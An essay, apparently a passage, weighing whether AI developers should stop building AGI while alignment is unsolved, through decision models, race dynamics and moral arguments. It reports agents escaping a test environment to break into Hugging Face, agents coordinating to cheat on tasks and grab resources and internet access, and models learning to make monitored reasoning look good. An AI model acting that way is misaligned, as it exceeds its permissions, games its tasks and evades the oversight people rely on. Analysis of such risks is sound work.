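# Whether AI developers should refrain from building AGI while safety problems remain unsolved

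## The choice facing a developer that doubts its own safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build it. Some of their senior researchers say that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably safe. The companies continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they fear that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build AGI first. Each company therefore has to weigh the harm its own system might do against the harm another developer's system might do instead.

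A developer is a company or other body that trains the most capable AI models. The frontier means both the most capable models at a given time and the work to surpass them.

### AGI, alignment and catastrophe

Nobody has settled where AGI begins. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which work counts or how to measure it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept", which led Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, to conclude that it has become a marketing term. Specialists quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI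 era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) disputed that OpenAI had reached AGI.

The choice does not depend much on exactly where AGI begins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), points out in *An Alien Mind* that an AI can become very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. A developer that has already passed an agreed threshold must still decide whether to build its next model, and eventually whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people in nearly every field.

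Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Pachocki divides it into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is about whether the system tries to accomplish the goal people set for it. Value alignment is about whether it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. An agent can do well on goal alignment and badly on value alignment, for example if it finishes a hard task by ignoring a limit that any decent employee would respect.

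Catastrophe here means that somebody builds AGI and it goes disastrously and irreversibly wrong for everyone. Public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI disaster, use looser definitions. Axios' *How AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who give a figure mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe even if most people survive it, because nobody could reverse it. It is also what Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, mainly fears. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it" (quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

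### Three points at which to stop

"Refraining" could mean not training a model, not using it internally, or not releasing it. Training is the long computation that produces the model; OpenAI used more than 100,000 processors to train Astra. Internal use starts when staff use the model within the company for tests, programming or AI research. Release gives outsiders access.

The mildest form of restraint is to delay or limit a model's release. OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety tests after it saw that the model's hacking abilities might reach the level it classes as "critical". It then offered the model to a limited set of organizations before the public, and kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. None of this slowed the next model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that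 OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, six days before Astra came out. Over the same summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models. A company can therefore truthfully say that it has paused something while its models' capabilities continue to rise.

A model that has not been released to the public may still be in use inside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now handle a good deal of its research support, and that the company stresses that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Withholding release protects against misuse by customers but offers little protection against a model that acts on its own during testing.

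That second danger became a public concern in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The economic damage was small, but OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, and Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents of its own.

The incident had a large effect on opinion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the incident and AI's growing part in building its own successors were the two things that convinced him that developers must slow the growth of capabilities. He argues that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could have done catastrophic damage. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations puts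 the incident first among three causes of a wider shift in public opinion, ahead of evidence of misuse by people and the accumulation of warnings.

### What developers say they have not solved

Pachocki published his essay on September 6, 2026, three days after Astra's release. He believes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Some headlines overstated this claim. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, but he does not call for an immediate end to training.

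He sees generalization as the underlying difficulty. Training covers a limited range of situations, and a more capable model works further outside that range. He finds a weakness in each of the two main methods available to developers. They can reward a model for behavior that fits a written set of principles, which works well in the average case but depends on training having covered the right situations. Or they can choose training material that leads the model to pick up a good character in general, but enough further training on very hard objectives can teach the model to steer its good-seeming thoughts towards whatever achieves the goal.

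Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalize, so developers depend on checking them. OpenAI's main tool is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. The written reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, and supervision gives a model an incentive to make its text look good. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any. Yet he considers Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If he is right on both counts, OpenAI has become less able to confirm its models' alignment even as that alignment has improved, which makes the risk harder to estimate.

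Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, went further in responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* gives the statement in full. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he called the risk from current models low. He is concerned about later systems that can improve themselves.

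The post appeared weeks before Anthropic hoped to sell shares to the public, and some readers took it for fear marketing. Its second half is hard to reconcile with that reading, because a company gains little when its own alignment lead says it has no plan. The 10% figure is one informed person's judgment, and nobody has a method for checking it.

### The decision in numbers

A small expected-value calculation can illustrate the choice. Nobody has measured the quantities in it, but it shows which of them the decision depends on.

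Suppose a developer thinks that its own AGI would bring catastrophe with probability p, and a rival's AGI with probability q. If the developer refrains, the rival builds anyway with probability r. Safe AGI is worth 1, whoever builds it, and catastrophe is worth 0. A world in which both wait is worth v. The developer expects to arrive first if it builds, so building is worth 1 − p. Refraining is worth 1 − q if the rival goes ahead and v if it does not. The developer should therefore build when

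1 − p > r(1 − q) + (1 − r)v

Suppose a developer thinks AGI would cause a catastrophe with probability p = 0.2 if it builds and q = 0.4 if its rival does. Safe AGI is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and neither of them building is worth v = 0.95. Building is then worth 0.8. Refraining is worth 0.6 if the rival builds anyway, which has probability r, and 0.95 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.95 − 0.35r. The two options are equal when r is 0.15/0.35, or about 43%. If the rival is less likely than that to build, refraining is better, even though the developer thinks its rival is twice as dangerous.

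The threshold has a simple meaning. Its numerator, 0.15, is what the world loses on average if this developer builds when both could have waited. Its denominator, 0.35, is what the world loses if the rival does. Changing one number at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Change from the first example | Build only if r is above |
|---|---|
| None (p = 0.2, q = 0.4, v = 0.95) | 43% |
| Rival only slightly more dangerous (q = 0.25) | 75% |
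| Rival far more dangerous (q = 0.8) | 20% |
| Own AGI safer (p = 0.1) | 14% |
| Waiting more costly (v = 0.85) | 20% |

If the developer thinks its rival is exactly as careful as it is, the threshold rises to 100%, and the developer gains nothing by building AGI first. But if waiting is worth less than 0.8, the developer should build AGI regardless of what its rival does.

The decision therefore depends heavily on v, which is the hardest of the four to think about. It must include the chance of building AGI safely later. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post with a similar two-player model, makes the same allowance when it compares the value of the world continuing unchanged with the value of success now. But v must also account for the costs of delay. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, writes that not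 building AI deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. Someone who expects AGI to cure most diseases within a decade will set v lower than someone who thinks most of those cures would come anyway.

Published estimates of AI risk can't be used as p because they describe the world as a whole, combining every developer's systems and every rival's response. The formula requires two separate figures, one for each developer's AGI, and the case for building depends on the difference between them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a different event from extinction. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, says any estimate is a wild guess.

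The formula makes two simplifications, and their effect depends on who is using it. The first is that a developer that tries to build AGI will get there first. If it has only even odds against a rival that would race it, building is worth 0.7 instead of 0.8, and the threshold rises from 43% to about 71%. The second is that safe AGI counts as 1 whoever builds it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent evidently disagrees where China is concerned. He said in September 2026 that America cannot pause because the Chinese will not, and that if they pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". In the formula's terms, he puts r close to 1 and gives a rival's success very little value, even if the rival's system is safe. With both judgments, the formula favors building at almost any p.

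### When both developers reason this way

Suppose two developers each think their own AGI carries a 20% risk and the other's a 40% risk. Each expects the other to go ahead, so each compares an 80% chance of a safe outcome if it builds with a 60% chance if it refrains, and decides to build.

A and B cannot both be the more careful developer. If A is right about both of them, B's AGI is twice as dangerous as B believes, and B should not be trying to build it first. If neither is right, and both systems carry the 40% risk that each sees in the other, the outcome is worth 0.6, when it could have been worth 0.95 if both had waited. Even in the most favorable case, where each is right about itself and wrong about the other, the outcome is worth 0.8. Neither developer made an arithmetic error, yet by its own figures each would have preferred that both wait.

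Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, compared this choice in TIME in 2023 to one facing a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that "I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

Something close to A's belief exists at Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021, and it has pitched itself as the more responsible company ever since (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Coxon, who worked at both companies, says that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are locked in a race because they believe no rival will act as responsibly. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, named commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as reasons companies keep building. The evidence that OpenAI holds B's belief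 is weaker. Pachocki writes that OpenAI steers its research towards self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and he doubts that the field should collectively speed up such research greatly. He does not say that Anthropic is careless. The example assumes that the two developers hold mirror-image beliefs, but B needs only to think its rival somewhat worse to be caught in the same trap.

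Martin says that the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. The situation is more hopeful under the numbers above, because A would wait if it were sure that B would, since 0.95 beats 0.8. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and each side in it lacks a reason to trust the other. The prisoner's dilemma returns if the developers count their own profits instead of the world's welfare. This is plausible, since both companies were preparing in September 2026 to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars or more. A 2026 working paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, finds that firms in a large enough market race even when reaching AGI has negative expected value. Having more than two developers makes the problem worse, because the most optimistic of them can decide for everyone, which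 philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

People who accept all of this still give four answers to what a developer should do: stop, even if it stops alone; stay at the frontier and be careful there; slow down only together with its rivals, as the heads of several companies urged in September 2026; or build without delay. They disagree about whether a developer can trust its own estimate of p, how much fear of a rival raises the danger, and whether rivals have been as close as developers believed. They also disagree about whether sharing information eases a race, whether anyone could enforce a joint slowdown, and whether extra time would make AGI safer.

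## The case for stopping now, alone if necessary

The blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes the idea of a developer stopping alone without knowing whether anyone will follow, calls it SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, which says that companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, that their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, and that a country in the same position should ban or heavily restrict AI progress by itself.

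People who think a developer should stop now, even alone, start from different premises. Some think it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, whatever anyone else does. Some think AGI built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so it hardly matters who builds it. Others are less sure of either claim but expect a stop to change what rivals and governments do. Proof that rivals would ignore a stop would undermine this third argument but not the first.

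### Refusing to take part

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues on moral grounds that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should "maybe stop doing that". He allows for exceptions, but the builder must show "a damn good reason" to continue. He says he is not a deontologist, someone who believes certain acts are wrong regardless of their results, but he still thinks building such a thing looks wrong in that way.

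A presumption of this kind needs some threshold of risk, because almost any technology might conceivably kill everyone. The estimates that AI researchers give, such as Hubinger's of more than 10%, are well above any plausible threshold. Most of the people exposed to that risk have had no say in whether to take it, which is a large part of why critics consider taking it wrong and not merely unwise.

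Jacob Coxon acted on something close to this view. On September 8, 2026, he resigned from Anthropic after three years of working there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Axios, he left because he did not want to contribute to a race towards systems that he thinks will be difficult or impossible to control. He also gave up stock options that were two months from vesting, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

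Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a related argument about fairness between rivals in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He applies a version of the Golden Rule, which is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks the careful companies' plan fails this test because they believe they are the good side and must reach dangerous AI before the bad side does, and their rivals can say the same, often with equal sincerity. He considers the plan functionally the same as openly nationalist calls for America to dominate AI, though its tone is much more thoughtful.

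His argument works well against a developer's confidence in its own virtue. It helps less in deciding what to do about a rival who ignores the rule. If everyone followed the rule, nobody would build dangerous AI, but a single developer that broke it could cause the catastrophe. A person who refuses on moral grounds has to explain why refusal is still right when it may change nothing.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

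If a pretraining researcher quit Anthropic, the company could hire another, and if Anthropic itself stopped, OpenAI would carry on. Philosophers were debating this excuse for continuing in the 1970s, with weapons scientists as their main example.

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist with small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the work will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the post will go to a man without scruples who will pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would tell George to accept, because his family would have an income and the weapons research would go more slowly.

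Williams rejected this answer because he held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what we fail to prevent others from doing. If George must drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that useful, his actions merely serve other people's projects, and Williams called this an attack on his integrity.

Careful developers make almost the same argument as the colleague, that the work will happen anyway and had better be done by people who worry about it. Williams also gave a companion case that favours taking part. Jim, a traveller, finds a captain about to shoot twenty captives, and the captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought that Jim probably should, though he denied that this was obvious. So integrity can give way when enough lives are at stake. With AGI the number of lives is as large as it could be, which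 makes the developer's position look more like Jim's. But Jim can be fairly sure that nineteen people will live, while a developer that joins the race has only its own estimate that taking part makes the outcome safer.

Jonathan Glover discussed the excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He was more sympathetic than Williams to judging acts by their consequences, but he thought people who use the excuse often misjudge them. Refusing can encourage others to refuse, and taking part can make it easier for the next person to do so.

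Glover also answered people who say that their own share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has harmed one villager. If each takes a single bean from every bowl, no bandit noticeably harms any villager, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. The same reasoning applies to one researcher among the thousands who contribute to a model.

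The bean example shows that small contributions to a harm still count, but not that one person's withdrawal reduces the harm when a substitute is ready to make the same contribution. Some people would refuse even then. Glover discusses Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover was wary of treating this as a strict rule, because someone who followed it would avoid personal wrongdoing even when other people suffered as a result.

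The claim that others would build AGI anyway is currently close to true for a leading developer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (Krym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leading company stopped and nothing else changed, its nearest rival would reach the same capabilities a few months later. An individual researcher's departure would probably cause a shorter delay.

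Alexander has defended staying in the race by citing other cases of choosing the lesser evil. He supports one American party although he thinks both behave viciously. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender just because war is evil, or want any country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace (2026) replies in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* with cases in which the lesser evil is itself a route to disaster. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and citizens arm themselves to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In another, an employee's company works on AI safety while a competitor builds a doomsday device. The company then starts building one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly better at safety.

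Pace's cases fit AGI better than the Ukrainian one in that they involve a danger to everyone. A careful developer may put the chance of its own AGI killing everyone at one in five, and a Ukrainian victory would carry no such risk. But the Mexican case is about what a government should do, and a government can arrest both militias, whereas a developer can't arrest its rival. The doomsday company is closer to a real employee's situation, though the argument against staying there depends mostly on the device being certain to work as a weapon. Staying would be easier to defend if the careful company had a good chance of making its device harmless and the competitor didn't.

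### If every developer would fail

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behavior scores well. They don't design its aims directly, and the resulting aims may match the intended ones only in situations like those in training. A superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would have both reason and ability to take control of resources that people need. Developers would get no second attempt, because nobody would survive the first serious failure.

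The formula for a developer's choice shows what follows. With p and q as the risks from its own AGI and a rival's, r as the chance that the rival builds anyway, and v as the value of both waiting (safe AGI counts as 1), building is better when

1 − p > r(1 − q) + (1 − r)v

Suppose that the two developers are equally dangerous, so that q = p. Subtracting r(1 − p) from both sides gives

(1 − r)(1 − p) > (1 − r)v

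As long as the rival isn't certain to build, dividing both sides by 1 − r leaves 1 − p > v, so the decision doesn't depend on how likely the rival is to build. With p and q at 0.99, the developer should build only if waiting is worth less than 0.01, which would mean a world without AGI is nearly worthless. If the rival is certain to build, the two choices are worth the same, so the developer loses nothing by refraining.

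This result requires the developers' risks to be the same as well as high. If the developer's AGI has a 5% chance of going well and the rival's has a 1% chance, and v is 0.95, the developer should still build when it is more than about 96% sure that the rival will. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument gives a reason to think the risks are the same, because it concerns methods that all the developers share. On their argument, a company with kinder intentions that trains its models in the same way gets the same outcome.

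Amodei accepts the reasoning but disputes the numbers. He believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", in a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on Krym's post, puts figures on the disagreement. He argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic builds AGI quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does. This comparison assumes that somebody else will build it. With the same odds, the earlier worked example favored stopping unless the rival was more than 43% likely to go ahead.

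Evidence from 2026 supports part of the case for near-certain failure. In an anniversary post that shares the book's title, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) recount how groups of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Nobody had intended this, so it is good evidence that current training produces aims that developers didn't choose. It is weaker evidence that no developer could correct the problem before building something much more capable, which a p close to 1 also requires. Mowshowitz says that people who expect failure have good arguments, but he isn't fully convinced. His moral objection doesn't depend on near-certain failure, since he thinks a much lower chance of killing everyone is enough to justify it.

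### Stopping to change what others do

A developer that thinks it could probably build AGI safely may still have reason to stop if stopping makes its rivals more likely to stop too. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposes a way of stopping that is meant to have this effect. He complains that Alexander attacked a version of the idea in which a company simply stops and hopes.

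In Irving's plan, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped capability research. It may halt only its frontier training runs, or also the small experiments that lead up to them. It defines the pause to fit its existing teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits everyone. It moves its capability researchers to alignment work and to products based on its existing models, rather than dismissing them. It then invites other companies and countries to help strengthen the definition and, over time, make it compatible with their own work. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

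Irving argues that a company's promise to pause once its rivals do is not necessarily easier to get than a pause, though many people think it would be because the promise requires nothing unless the rivals act. Suppose Anthropic promised to stop when OpenAI stopped. OpenAI might then announce that it had halted large training runs but continue with small experiments, or it might merely be between two runs. Anthropic's managers would have to decide whether this counted, knowing that OpenAI could be acting with their promise in mind. Irving says companies seldom act on evidence like that. A company that pauses on its own terms only has to know what its own staff are doing.

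His plan runs into the same difficulty later, when the company must judge whether others have paused before resuming its own work. But when the evidence is unclear, a company that has already paused stays paused, at least until its investors lose patience, while one that has made a conditional promise keeps training.

A later example from Anthropic shows how unclear the evidence can be. On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Another commenter on Krym's post asked whether anyone could distinguish this from the company's normal cycle. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend the time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. A rival that had promised to match any real pause would have had to decide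 from outside the company whether this was one.

The option to resume makes a large difference to the arithmetic. In the example with risks of 20% and 40%, a permanent stop is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 57% chance of stopping too. Now suppose that the developer can resume if the rival carries on, but that the pause has made the rival more likely to reach AGI first by some amount d. If both wait, the world is better off by 0.15 than if the developer builds. Losing first place costs 0.2, the difference between an 80% and a 60% chance of a safe outcome. If f is the chance that the rival follows, pausing is better than building when

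0.15f > 0.2d(1 − f)

With only a 10% chance that the rival follows, the pause is worth trying as long as d is below about 8 percentage points. With a 20% chance, the limit is about 19 points. A pause that will probably fail can therefore be a good bet if d is small. But rivals need time to respond, and d grows the longer the developer waits for them.

### What a stop would cost

The main objection to any version of this plan is that a stop narrows the leader's margin and leaves less time for safety work at the end. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, raised it in a discussion of Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI*, an essay that disputes the idea that AGI is inevitable. He argued that if America slowed down without a firm agreement, China would draw closer, and both would have less room for alignment and less ability to pause later, when a pause would matter more. Shulman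 compared this to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. He said small cuts that leave a deterrent can be a useful gesture of good faith, but giving up a lead in AI would be a much greater sacrifice.

Larks, a forum user, described three ways Shulman could be wrong. The country that carried on might gain such a large lead that it had more time for safety than anyone had before. It might feel less hurried and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thought the first two were possible but unlikely. He saw some truth in the point about copying, but still expected the gap to narrow and most of the slowing to come early, when it is least valuable.

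Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, applies the same objection to companies. Monitoring and delay cost money, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored Decker's post, though he says that his views are independent of it.)

Shulman's argument is strongest against a whole country stopping. If only one American company stopped, the country would lose much less ground, because that company's American rivals would keep working. Amodei estimates that those companies are at most a few months apart, and at best 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leading company stopped, America's lead would shrink by those few months, and the world would gain only the same few months before someone reached the next level of capability. The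 direct harm and direct benefit of one company stopping are therefore both modest, and the case for it depends mostly on whether anyone would respond.

### What the warnings of September 2026 changed

No leading developer has tried Irving's plan, so the nearest evidence is what happened when insiders spoke out. Coxon's posts about his resignation had reached 100 million people by September 10, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Three days later they had 169 million views, which paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, puts at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Leike, who had led work on aligning superintelligence there, left in 2024 with similar complaints.

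Thompson (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that dozens of politicians, in America and elsewhere, called for new AI safety rules. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published his proposal for slowing the growth of capabilities.

It is harder to say how much of this Coxon caused. Pachocki had published his own warning two days before the resignation, and the public already knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei doesn't list the resignation among his reasons for wanting a slower pace. View counts measure attention, and people can watch a warning without changing their minds. The US government's position didn't change that week, and Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause on the day Coxon resigned.

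The developers kept going too. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) pointed out on September 28 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models since calling for a slower pace. rahulxyz traces the pattern to 2023, when the heads of the same companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI and then sped up. Anthropic's later six-week delay is a partial exception, although Amodei presented it as a way to meet a higher safety standard, not as a reply to critics.

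On this evidence, quitting increased Coxon's influence. Inside Anthropic he was one of many pretraining researchers, and his public posts reached more people than almost any employee ever does. An alignment researcher would give up more by leaving, because the company might then build the same model with less safety work. A company that stopped would also risk losing influence, since governments and rivals listen to developers partly because of their models. Irving's plan limits that loss by keeping the staff together and the products on sale. Mowshowitz similarly thinks extreme forms of SURA could hurt the world's chances if the race continues, but he expects reasonable forms to help even then.

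### Stopping too much and stopping too little

Katja Grace thinks the debate gives far too much weight to the danger of over-regulating AI. In Grace (2026), *Live disagreements with people around me*, she calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation. She considers a badly designed rule a small error because it will often just slow things down by accident. She also doubds that people who stopped AI would fail to restart it for an extremely long time, since they will remember that it exists if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares this worry to refusing to let anyone put out the fire you are standing in, in case you can never get warm again.

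Delay would do more harm than she allows. If AGI would cure major diseases within a decade, as Amodei expects, each year of waiting would mean a great many preventable deaths. But people who lived through the delay could still build AGI later, while nobody could undo a catastrophe, so her asymmetry holds unless the risk is very small or a stop is likely to last for generations.

This argument applies less well to one company acting alone. Humanity could return to AI research after a long break with most of its knowledge intact, but a company that stopped for two years while its rivals carried on might lose its researchers and customers to them and be unable to return to the frontier.

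## The case for careful developers staying at the frontier

People who want careful developers to stay at the frontier think a company that drops out loses its chance to affect how everyone else builds AGI. A careful company near the front, they argue, can set practices that its rivals copy and influence governments when they write laws. It can also build up a lead over the next developer and use the extra time to work on safety when AI becomes most dangerous.

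Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. Anthropic's chief executive relies mainly on the arguments about good practice and influence. Scott Alexander's defense of staying in the race depends on the argument about the lead.

### Practices that rivals copy

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his theory the "Race to the Top". Before he founded Anthropic, he already thought that the chance of an AI disaster depended on how developers built AI, including how carefully they trained a model, how well they could see what it was doing, and whether they would hold it back when something looked wrong. People often asked him whether AI's benefits were worth its dangers, as if that chance were fixed. In his view, a careful company could lower the risk from its own models and, by example, from other companies'.

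Other companies can adopt safety methods once someone publishes them, and detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. Amodei's main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. When a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them this. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

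Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that candidates might cite a practice merely to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about what recruits want. That seems a minor problem, since a rival that adopts a good practice by mistake has still adopted it. Which practices can spread this way matters more. Amodei calls the practice only "X", so his readers can't tell how much the companies that adopted it gave up. Publishing more safety research requires fairly little sacrifice, but a few disappointed recruiters are unlikely to persuade a rival to lose a month by copying another company's delay.

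CA23, a pseudonymous forum user and one of Anthropic's harsher critics, accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Amodei concedes that although a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz draws on both concessions to argue against him. He says that if Anthropic leads on capabilities and safety, its rivals will race it on both, which is a bad tradeoff for anyone who thinks Anthropic's own safety standard is far too low. He adds that Anthropic could get much of the benefit from second place.

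The earlier two-developer example shows how these effects can cancel out. A developer whose AGI carries a 20% risk has even odds of beating a rival whose AGI carries a 40% risk, so racing is worth 0.7. If the developer's good example cuts the rival's risk to 30%, racing is worth 0.75. But if the developer's presence also makes both companies hurry, and this adds five percentage points to each risk, the value falls back to 0.7. Nobody has measured either effect.

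### Influence on the law

A government can make a company's rivals accept an expensive precaution, which the company can't do itself. CA23 lists influence on policy among the main points in favor of Anthropic's strategy, because commercial success helps a company get policymakers to listen.

Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with employee-like access and report on its safety practices. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry. This fits his theory, though he doesn't show that Anthropic's example led to the Accord's position.

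A draft federal AI safety bill that leaked in October 2026 reflects less well on Anthropic, which had written it and shared it with a small number of congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that policymakers had wanted to see its proposals as a bill, and that the text left out some things Anthropic would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it is asking for, and that Anthropic had asked for too little. His main complaint, which he repeated in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that the bill would have overridden a great deal of state law. He wasn't sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

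The episode is good evidence that a frontier company has influence, since congressional offices were interested in its draft, but weaker evidence that the influence makes the law stricter. Amodei's November essay was closer to what the critics wanted. He wrote that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed.

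In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than the competition. He is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and he doesn't think Anthropic's leaders are doing this. Soares reports that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon's resignation and came closest to an answer when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. If politicians listen to Amodei because he runs a leading company, he wastes some of the influence that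 is supposed to justify running it when he answers evasively.

### Alexander's Plans A and C

Like the people he criticizes, Scott Alexander thinks the best outcome would be for all companies and governments to agree on a pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks this probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of surviving therefore lies in what he calls Plan C. Mowshowitz describes Plan C as a label for everything other than a global pause. Alexander prefers a version in which the companies that take alignment most seriously pause among themselves.

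Vitalik Buterin, who opposes the plan, divides it into four steps. First, the careful companies race to widen their lead over the rest. They agree to pause when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They then put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible, and release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

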